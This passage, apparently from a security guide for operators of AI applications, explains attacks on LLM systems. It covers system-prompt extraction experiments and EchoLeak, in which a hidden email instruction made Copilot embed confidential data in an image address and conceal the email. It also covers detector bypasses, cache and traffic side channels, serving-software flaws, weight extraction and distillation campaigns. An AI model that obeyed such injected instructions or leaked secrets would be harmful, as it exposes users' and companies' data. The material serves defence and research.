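- Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site on which anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.

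Restricting individual addresses is safer but can still let data leak. Claude's web-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. An operator reviewing an allowlist should ask whether an outsider could learn anything from which addresses the model opens.

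### Secrets in the system prompt

The model can also reveal its system prompt. In 2023, for example, a user extracted the instructions for Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its internal name, Sydney. A leak does little harm if the prompt contains only instructions such as "answer briefly", but it is serious if the prompt contains a database password.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented secrets in a system prompt and tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Both the attacker and the target used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. In one successful message, the attacker asked for a script to check whether secrets had been properly hidden, and said the script needed the real ones.

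| Configuration | Rounds until a severe leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Filter on the user's message | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above defences, without an output filter | None in 500, but 23 minor leaks |
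| Output filter alone | No leak in 500 |
| All defences, including the output filter | No leak in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, so no wording can change its rule. In repeated tests, the two configurations that included the filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

This result is weaker than it looks because the test's scoring also searched for exact text. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. The test also covered only secrets in system prompts. An output filter can search for a known password, but it has no list of every harmful payment or misleading summary to search for. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends limiting access to sensitive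 AI systems until tools like the company's have checked them.

Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts doesn't depend on the filter. The shop's software can hold the database password and use it when the model requests an order lookup, so the model never sees it. The shop should also assume customers will eventually read its system prompt. If the prompt contains an unadvertised discount code, customers may find and share it.

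### Asking a person and keeping logs

Some actions are too consequential to leave to automatic checks, but people are bad at reviewing a long series of permission requests. Willison reports an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its auto mode, which decides on commands without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

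Anthropic published the study when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. It also reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any automatic check could catch an instruction to install a harmless-looking software package that secretly steals data.

Operators should ask for approval rarely and make each request easy to judge. A shop could require approval only for refunds above $200. The request should show the amount and recipient taken directly from the pending payment, because an injection may have affected the model's description of it.

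Logs should record which documents the model read, each tool call with its arguments, whether the software allowed the call, and which user was logged in. The operator can then trace a strange refund back to the page that caused it. The operator's logs may not cover tools that the platform runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an attacker. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have no record of it.

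### Injection detectors

Several platforms also offer detectors that scan incoming text for injections, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor was one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues bypassed more than 90% of the time. Zenity Labs, a security company with an interest in showing the limits of Microsoft's controls, has demonstrated an attack that got past them and extracted customer records.

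A detector that blocks every fixed attack in a test can still miss adaptive ones. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. It did worst when the user had let outside text determine what the agent should do. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker can write the injection as another item on the list. Adaptive attacks on such tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

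Detectors also remove harmless text that the agent needs. With either PIGuard or another detector, ProtectAI, agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks. A detector can still stop crude attacks and warn the operator of attempts, but Willison considers even a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security. Having a detector isn't a good reason for an operator to give an assistant more access.

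### EchoLeak: from an email to stolen data

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. The flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, required the attacker only to send an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection detector misses it.
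2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential internal material.
3. The hidden instructions make Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. They also tell it not to mention the email.
4. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary links, but the attacker uses another format, which puts the address at the end of the text. The filter doesn't recognise it.
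5. The address belongs to an image, so the employee's application tries to load it automatically.
6. The application blocks images from unknown sites, but it allows a Microsoft Teams service that can fetch other addresses. That service passes the request, with the stolen data, to the attacker.

The operator's measures would have worked at different points, and some wouldn't have worked at all.

| Measure | Effect on EchoLeak |
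|---|---|
| Injection detector | Failed at step 1 |
| Removing unneeded data | Stops it at step 2, if Copilot can't combine outside email with internal files |
| Enforcing the user's permissions | Doesn't stop it, because the employee could already open the files |
| Checking tool calls | Stops it at step 3 only if the software also checks addresses in answers |
| Controlling output | Stops it at step 4 by removing all outside links and images, or at step 6 by blocking services that can relay data |
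| Asking a person | Doesn't stop it unless loading an outside image requires approval |
| Logging | Doesn't stop it, but could help investigators find the email |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. The company rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

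Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection stole data from a working product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw that a researcher found in February 2024, in which a phishing email could make Copilot put inbox data into a link, though the user had to click it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found EchoLeak, which needed no click.

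Copilot is a finished application, so Microsoft was its operator as well as its host. Customers could limit what Copilot read but couldn't repair its link filter or list of approved sites. A company that builds its own email assistant on a model provider's API controls both parts and would have to repair them itself.

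## Keeping customers' requests apart inside the serving stack

An operator can limit and log what its own application does, but some leaks happen on the hosting platform's servers, which run many customers' requests together. The attacker never touches the operator's application, so nothing unusual appears in its logs. Customers who share a service are called tenants, and keeping their data apart is called tenant isolation.

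### Why a cached prompt comes back sooner

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same thousand tokens, the platform can compute their keys and values once, store them in the prompt cache and reuse them.

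Requests can share cached computation only for tokens that match from the first one onward. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests that open identically, "translate this sentence into English" and "translate this sentence into French", which can share everything before the last word. If the opening of one is reworded, they can share nothing.

According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, prompt caching reduces latency by up to 80% for prompts over 10,000 tokens. OpenAI also discounts cached input by up to 95%.

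A platform can leak information about one customer's prompts when it lets another customer's request reuse the results it stored for them. Suppose an attacker has obtained what looks like a shop's confidential system prompt. They send it to the same platform and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that the prompt is genuine and that somebody used it recently. The attacker must already have the exact text, and doesn't learn who used it.

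### An audit of 17 commercial APIs

To find out which platforms shared caches in this way, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The main test used two accounts:

1. The "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between 1 and 25 times.
2. The "attacker" account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measures the time to the first token.
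3. For comparison, the attacker also times a completely new random prompt.
4. The researchers repeat this until they have 250 timings of each kind.

When a prompt begins with random letters, it is practically impossible that anyone else has sent the same beginning. The researchers could tell how widely a platform shared its cache by using two accounts in the same organisation or in separate ones.

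In one test, Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers for search. Six replies took between 32 and 39 milliseconds, and the other 19 took between 76 and 280. None of the first nine replies was fast, but three of the last four were. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI spread requests at random over several servers with separate caches, so a repeat was unlikely to find the prompt cached until enough of the servers had received it.

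A few fast replies could also be luck, so the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements. Let F₁(t) be the share of replies to repeated beginnings that arrive within time t, and F₂(t) the share for new prompts. The test finds the largest gap:

D = the highest value of F₁(t) − F₂(t) at any time t.

Without caching, both sets come from the same distribution, and D should be small. With n timings in each set, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is roughly

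p ≈ e^(−nD²).

Of the 25 replies above, 6 arrived within 50 milliseconds, a share of 0.24. If none of the replies to 25 new prompts arrived that fast, the gap would be 0.24 and p would be e^(−1.44), or about one in four, which is too high to rule out chance. The same gap with 250 timings of each kind gives a p of about one in two million, which still misses the threshold of less than one in 100 million that Gu and colleagues required. In their actual test of this model, with accounts in separate organisations and 25 victim requests each time, p was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41.

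The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Perplexity, shared a cache across all customers of at least one model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. The researchers reported their findings privately, and at least five providers then made changes. OpenAI fixed the model in the example before publication. The list of providers is therefore out of date, but anyone can still use the method, which cost less than $9 per test.

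### From checking a guess to recovering a prompt

Gu and colleagues could check a guessed prompt but couldn't recover an unknown one. Recovery requires picking the right next token from many candidates at each step, and one mistake makes the later steps fail. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first request puts the guess in the cache.

Wu and colleagues recovered prompts on their own server. Their attack, PromptPeek, used the scheduling rule in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. When several requests are waiting, SGLang first serves the one with the longest cached beginning. The attacker sends many requests that differ only in the next token, and the one served before the others contains the right token. The attacker then adds that token and repeats the process.

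The attack recovered the user's input, fully or in part, 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template around it, and succeeded 95% of the time without that knowledge. With the template, the attack needed 60 requests to uncover a user's gender, age, weight and height. These results come from one graphics chip running Llama 2, under a rule that gives a much clearer signal than response times over the internet. They should concern operators who run SGLang for several customers, but they are weaker evidence about large commercial platforms.

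### Why hiding the fast reply fails

One possible defence is to keep the shared cache but delay fast replies so that they take as long as slow ones. Customers lose the speed, but the platform still saves computation. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that the saved time reappears elsewhere.

A serving program works in steps and processes a limited number of tokens in each. If a request needs less work because its beginning is in the cache, every request waiting behind it is processed sooner. To check whether some text is in the cache, an attacker can send it with a burst of short requests behind it and time when the short ones finish. On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Delaying the reply to the tested text doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to see that reply.

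Sun and Xiao measure success as an "advantage":

advantage = P(attacker answers "cached" when it is) − P(attacker answers "cached" when it isn't).

A perfect attacker scores 1 and one who guesses scores 0. On one server running real recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, a single test scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Another experiment used an application that retrieves passages from Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question tried to identify which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker was right in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by guessing.

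Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service. The attack is better for confirming a specific suspicion than for searching widely. They calculate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is in the cache. That minimum falls to 14% if only one in 1,000 is.

Other defences that keep the shared cache also have gaps:

- Random delays have to be long. In Sun and Xiao's tests, reducing the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds on every response, depending on the attack.
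- *CacheSolidarity*, which flags cached text when its reuse looks suspicious, still reveals the first match. The flags also leak, and an attacker could read them with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.
- *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* proposes sharing only text that a detector considers harmless, but an attacker can still test for whatever the platform shares.
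- *Mirage* (2026) disguises response times once it detects the pattern of someone trying many continuations. An attacker who tests one complete text might never produce that pattern.

Sun and Xiao prove that a customer who gets any benefit from text that other accounts stored can measure that benefit. If k other accounts have sent the text and the platform allows leakage of at most ε, the customer's gain is at most of order k × ε. With no leakage, only the provider can keep the savings. They therefore recommend separate caches for customers who don't trust each other.

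### What separate caches cost, and who has them

Researchers disagree about how much separating caches reduces efficiency. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that separation removes most of the cache's benefit, and the selective-sharing system above processed up to 2.66 times as much work as designs with separate caches. Gu and colleagues expect a small loss, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning.

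Both can be right, because the savings from sharing a cache between customers depend on the traffic. Thousands of people using the same coding agent send the same long public instructions, while requests from two unrelated shops have almost no text in common. A furniture shop loses little from a cache limited to its own account, since all its customers' requests begin with the same system prompt. Platforms can also share the cache for the public part of a request and separate what follows. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) modelled this for coding agents in *KeyPooling* and found that it raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

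Large providers have mostly chosen separation by customer:

| Service | Who shares a cache | How to divide it further |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One organisation | A separate organisation |
| Anthropic's API | One workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | Up to 100 workspaces |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | One organisation | A separate organisation |
| vLLM run by the operator | Everyone who uses the server | A secret value, or "salt", added to each request's cache key |

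An operator that moves from Anthropic's API to Bedrock can therefore lose a boundary between its departments without changing its application. The last row matters to anyone serving open-weight models with vLLM, another common serving program. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang look up cached text only by its content, regardless of who sent it. All customers therefore share one cache unless the operator adds a salt for each customer.

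Many companies reach models through a gateway, which forwards requests from many customers to several providers. If the gateway uses one account for all its customers, it undoes the provider's separation, because the provider treats them as a single customer. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways, and none gave each customer a separate provider account by default. With a shared account, customers of each gateway could detect one another's cached text. The same was true on OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, for 12 of the 28 models tested. The API reports how many input tokens came from the cache, so the attacker didn't have to measure response times.

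The furniture shop is an intermediary too, since all its customers use one account with the provider. If a customer could guess the exact beginning of another's message, a faster answer might confirm the guess. The shop can prevent this by inserting a random code for each customer directly after the system prompt. Different customers' requests still share the system prompt, but they stop matching at the code. Customers can't choose the code or put text before it, so they can't reproduce the beginning of another customer's request. The shop should also avoid passing on the count of cached tokens to customers.

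### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper doesn't need an account with the platform. Encryption hides the content of internet traffic, but not the size or timing of each packet. When an application streams its answer, it sends packets as the model generates the text. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length in characters.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a 2024 attack in which Weiss and colleagues worked out the sequence of token lengths from the packets, then trained a language model to write plausible sentences that fit it. "I have a rash", for example, would appear as a particular sequence of short tokens. Many sentences fit any short sequence, but assistants' answers are predictable enough for the model to recover some of the text.

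McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic. Their attacker could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings. For the test, they used wordings of the money-laundering question that they had left out of the training data.

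Each classifier's score reflects how many target conversations it found and how many of its alarms were correct. Guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, at 71%, followed by Microsoft's Phi-3.5 at 77% and Amazon's Nova Pro at 78%.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,001 concerned the target topic. The study had too few ordinary conversations to measure such a rare error, which weakens the projection. Even if the classifier had been tested on all 11,716 ordinary conversations and raised no false alarm, the true rate could still be about 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. The eavesdropper would find only 0.2 target conversations on average in the same traffic,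 so as few as 7% of the alarms might be right. The attack clearly extracts information, but the study doesn't show that it could reliably pick out individuals from a whole country's traffic.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

Providers can disguise the traffic in three main ways. Padding adds a random amount of meaningless text to each packet. Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves fewer sizes and gaps to measure but makes the answer appear in bursts. Injection sends decoy packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

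| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or found that batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried. But Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time, and the best classifier still scored 91% on it. Padding hides packet sizes but not timing, which probably explains much of the leak that remained. McDonald and Bar Or think this leak is probably too small to exploit with current methods, though better classifiers could change that.

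Cloudflare, which runs models on its network, added padding after the 2024 attack. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a similar method after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some providers declined to act, and others never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, probably for efficiency.

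A provider's padding protects only the connection to whoever called its API. When a customer uses the furniture shop's assistant, the answer travels from the platform to the shop's server and then to the customer's browser. If the shop's server extracts each token and streams it on, the padding is lost, and someone on the customer's Wi-Fi can again measure each token's length. The operator has to do its own padding or batching on this second connection.

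### Bugs in the serving software

Separate caches and padding don't help if an attacker can take over the server. Serving programs are large and change quickly, and they contain ordinary software bugs, like the one behind the leak of ChatGPT users' payment details that Moia and colleagues mention. Three flaws in vLLM show how much the conditions for an attack can vary:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
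|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444 | A network connection to an internal port, on a server using an add-on called Mooncake | Version 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-62164 | Permission to send requests containing ready-made embeddings instead of text | Version 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22778 | The ability to send requests to a server whose model accepts video | Version 0.14.1 |

The Mooncake flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The add-on, which moves cached results between machines, used pickle, a Python data format that can contain commands that run when a program opens the data. Anyone who could reach the port could therefore run code on the server. A firewall that closes internal ports to outsiders would have blocked this attack, but not the other two, which arrive as requests to the model. In November 2025, the security firm Oligo reported that developers had copied the same unsafe use of pickle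 between several serving programs, including SGLang. An operator that switches programs after a flaw may therefore find the same flaw in the replacement.

### Flipping bits in a graphics chip's memory

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and reading one row of memory over and over can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to flip bits on ordinary computers for years. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, which did the same on Nvidia's A6000 graphics chip. Flipping one well-chosen bit in an image-recognition model's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

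The attack works only if the attacker can run their own program on the chip that holds the victim's model, and if the chip's error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, is off. Someone who only sends text to the model can't carry it out. The researchers found no flips on the A100, a chip more common in data centres. Turning on error correction stops the attack but can slow a model by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. The attack is a concern for people who rent part of a chip while strangers run programs on the rest.

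### Who installs the fix

In a hosted service, the host has to update the serving program and configure the chips. Customers usually can't see which version is running, so they depend on the host to act quickly.

An operator that runs downloaded weights on its own machines takes over all of this work. It has to follow security announcements for its serving program, install updates, close internal ports, turn off features it doesn't use and separate its customers' caches. If it rents machines instead, the cloud company decides whether unrelated customers share a chip, but the operator still has to update the serving program. Running the model in-house keeps the data away from a model provider, but a small team that updates vLLM twice a year may be less secure than a large platform that shares its servers among thousands of customers.

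### What the operator can ask for, test and buy

Operators that use a hosted model can still find out what protection they are getting. The contract or documentation should answer these questions:

- Which accounts share a cache, and how long do entries stay in it?
- Does the platform pad or batch streamed answers?
- Does any gateway combine several customers under one provider account?
- How soon does the host install security updates, and does it tell customers about serious flaws?

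A "zero data retention" agreement doesn't rule out caching, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Sun and Xiao report that providers say they keep cached results for about five minutes to 24 hours. On Anthropic's API, developers have to turn caching on, so an operator with very sensitive prompts can leave it off and pay the full price.

Operators can also check for a shared cache. Sun and colleagues describe a four-request test that needs two accounts, A and B, and two long random texts. Account A sends the first text, B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends the other text. The API reports how many tokens each request took from the cache. If the four counts are zero, positive, positive and zero, the accounts share a cache. If only A's repeat is positive, the test found no sharing on that route. This result is less conclusive because B's request may have gone to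 a different server. The operator should therefore repeat the test.

Turning off streaming hides the timing of each part of the answer from someone watching the network, but they can still see the answer's total size and how long it took. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that used total response time to infer which language a model was translating into. Turning off streaming also does nothing against Sun and Xiao's cache attack, which uses one-token replies. It also makes the customer wait for the complete text, which may be acceptable for a medical or legal assistant but is hardly worth it for questions about products such as lamps.

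Some platforms sell dedicated capacity, meaning servers that run only one customer's requests. This removes other customers from the cache and the queue if the contract covers the whole path a request takes, not just the chips. Dedicated capacity costs more because the customer pays for the servers even when they are idle. The operator's own users still share the servers with each other.

Confidential computing protects customers from the host rather than from each other. The processor encrypts data in memory and produces a signed record of the software it is running, which the customer can check before sending anything. This makes it much harder for the host's staff, or someone who has broken into its other systems, to read prompts. It doesn't change packet sizes or response times, or remove bugs like the ones in vLLM from the approved software. An operator worried about other customers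 should therefore ask for separate caches or dedicated capacity first, and pay for confidential computing if it also needs protection from the host.

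## Abuse through API accounts: copied models, stolen keys and costly requests

Some attackers need only an API account. They can use their own to collect the outputs they need to imitate the model, or a stolen one to run the model at the account owner's expense. A single request in these attacks often looks harmless, so the defence depends mainly on what the API returns, how much each account can use and whether anyone notices a pattern across requests.

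### Working out part of a model from its scores

A model's last step before choosing a token is a multiplication. By then the model has condensed everything it has read into a list of d numbers, h. It multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, contains one score per token, and the serving software turns these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than d. Early Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and a d between 4,096 and 8,192. The 32,000 scores can't vary independently, because the same few thousand numbers determine all of them.

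A toy model with four tokens and d = 2 shows what this gives away. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "lamp" and (2, −1) for "sofa". Three prompts then produce these scores:

| Prompt | h (hidden from the attacker) | yes | no | lamp | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

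In every column, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be some combination of the scores for A and B. The attacker concludes that d is 2, because only two of the lists are independent.

The same scores also reveal W, but in a transformed form. The columns for A and B give each token a pair of numbers: (1, 3) for "yes", (2, 1) for "no", (3, 4) for "lamp" and (0, 5) for "sofa". These pairs are related to each other in the same way as the rows of W, though the numbers differ. "Lamp" is still "yes" plus "no", and "sofa" is still twice "yes" minus "no". In general the attacker recovers WG, where G is an unknown d × d table of numbers. More queries don't reveal G, because different values of W and h can produce the same scores. For instance, the scores would stay the same if the provider doubled every number in W and halved every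 number in h.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into a working attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every new list look slightly independent of the earlier ones. So they measured how much each independent direction contributed to the scores and looked for the point where the contributions suddenly became tiny. Their estimate of d was within one of the true value on five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

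### What the attack cost and what providers changed

None of the commercial APIs that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every score. Several did return log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens. They also let the caller add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. Developers use this to make a model favour or avoid certain words, but an attacker can use it to push four obscure tokens into the top five, next to the token R that would normally come first. For each obscure token i and bias B,

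score of i − score of R = log probability of i − log probability of R − B.

Suppose a token with a bias of 10 has a log probability of −0.1, and an unbiased token has one of −2.4. The difference between their original scores is −0.1 + 2.4 − 10, or −7.7. Repeating this with four new tokens at a time recovers all the scores for one prompt, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 8,000 queries.

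With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| OpenAI model | d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering W, up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

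OpenAI confirmed that all five values of d were correct. The researchers recovered W only for the first two models and deleted the data afterwards.

This was the first time anyone had extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model, but it fell far short of copying one. W holds about 131 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, or 2% of the total, and 0.4% in the 65-billion version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, whose calculations aren't simple multiplications.

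In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Combining logit bias with log probabilities had made the attack ten times cheaper, so a provider can refuse requests that use both. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped callers from combining log probabilities with "echo", an option that returned the probabilities for the prompt as well as the answer. If a provider only withholds the probabilities, an attacker can still recover the scores by raising a token's bias until the model outputs it, though the best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

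The provider and the host are responsible for all of these fixes because they decide what the API returns. A furniture shop that shows its customers only finished text does not reveal any scores to them.

### Distillation: training a rival on the answers

An attacker can copy a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. The attacker writes many prompts, collects the target's answers and trains another model to give similar ones (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*). AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a competitor does it against the provider's terms.

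Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for training. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that Claude acted as DeepSeek's reward model. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

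Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it from proxy services, which resell it through large pools of fraudulent accounts. Some of these accounts are on Anthropic's API and some are on other companies' cloud platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service replaced it.

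The February figures average only about 670 exchanges per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests in that time, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop the campaigns.

Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in September 2026, and named seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals:

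| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent almost three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 a day from each. Every request included the same added instruction, which made Claude show its reasoning before it answered. The volume and the repeated text should be easier to detect than the traffic Anthropic described in February.

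Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. It counted nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The difference between the two counts doesn't show how fast the campaign grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have since traced more traffic to Alibaba.

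Some of the September cases also involved other people's data. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, one Kimi user had uploaded Chinese surveillance data, which Anthropic could then see. An operator that sends customers' data to a model provider therefore depends on that provider not to pass it on.

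### The replies, and how strong the evidence is

OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies were getting round its restrictions through third-party routers, and that they had moved from copying reasoning to more complex methods that also generate and clean training data. According to Just Security, three leading American developers disclosed such attacks in February.

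In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation against six companies. Their publication, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets, along with Claude and GPT.

The companies have said almost nothing. None of the three accused in February had replied in public when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to NDTV Profit, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond. The Chinese government did reply to the agencies. Its foreign ministry, quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. National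 Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also argued that American developers distil Chinese models and that Washington applies a double standard.

Several providers describe large numbers of fraudulent accounts sending large numbers of requests, so this pattern is fairly well supported. It is harder for outsiders to check who sent the requests. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but it hasn't published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory gets at least one date wrong. It dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists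 include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

How much the copying helped is even less certain. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic can't measure them precisely. Counts of exchanges aren't a reliable measure either, because some exchanges were relayed customer requests or ordinary programming work.

### Defending against distillation

Anthropic describes four defences: classifiers that look for distillation patterns, sharing information with other companies, stricter checks on new accounts, and changes that make answers less useful for training. The stricter checks apply to education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that attackers exploited most.

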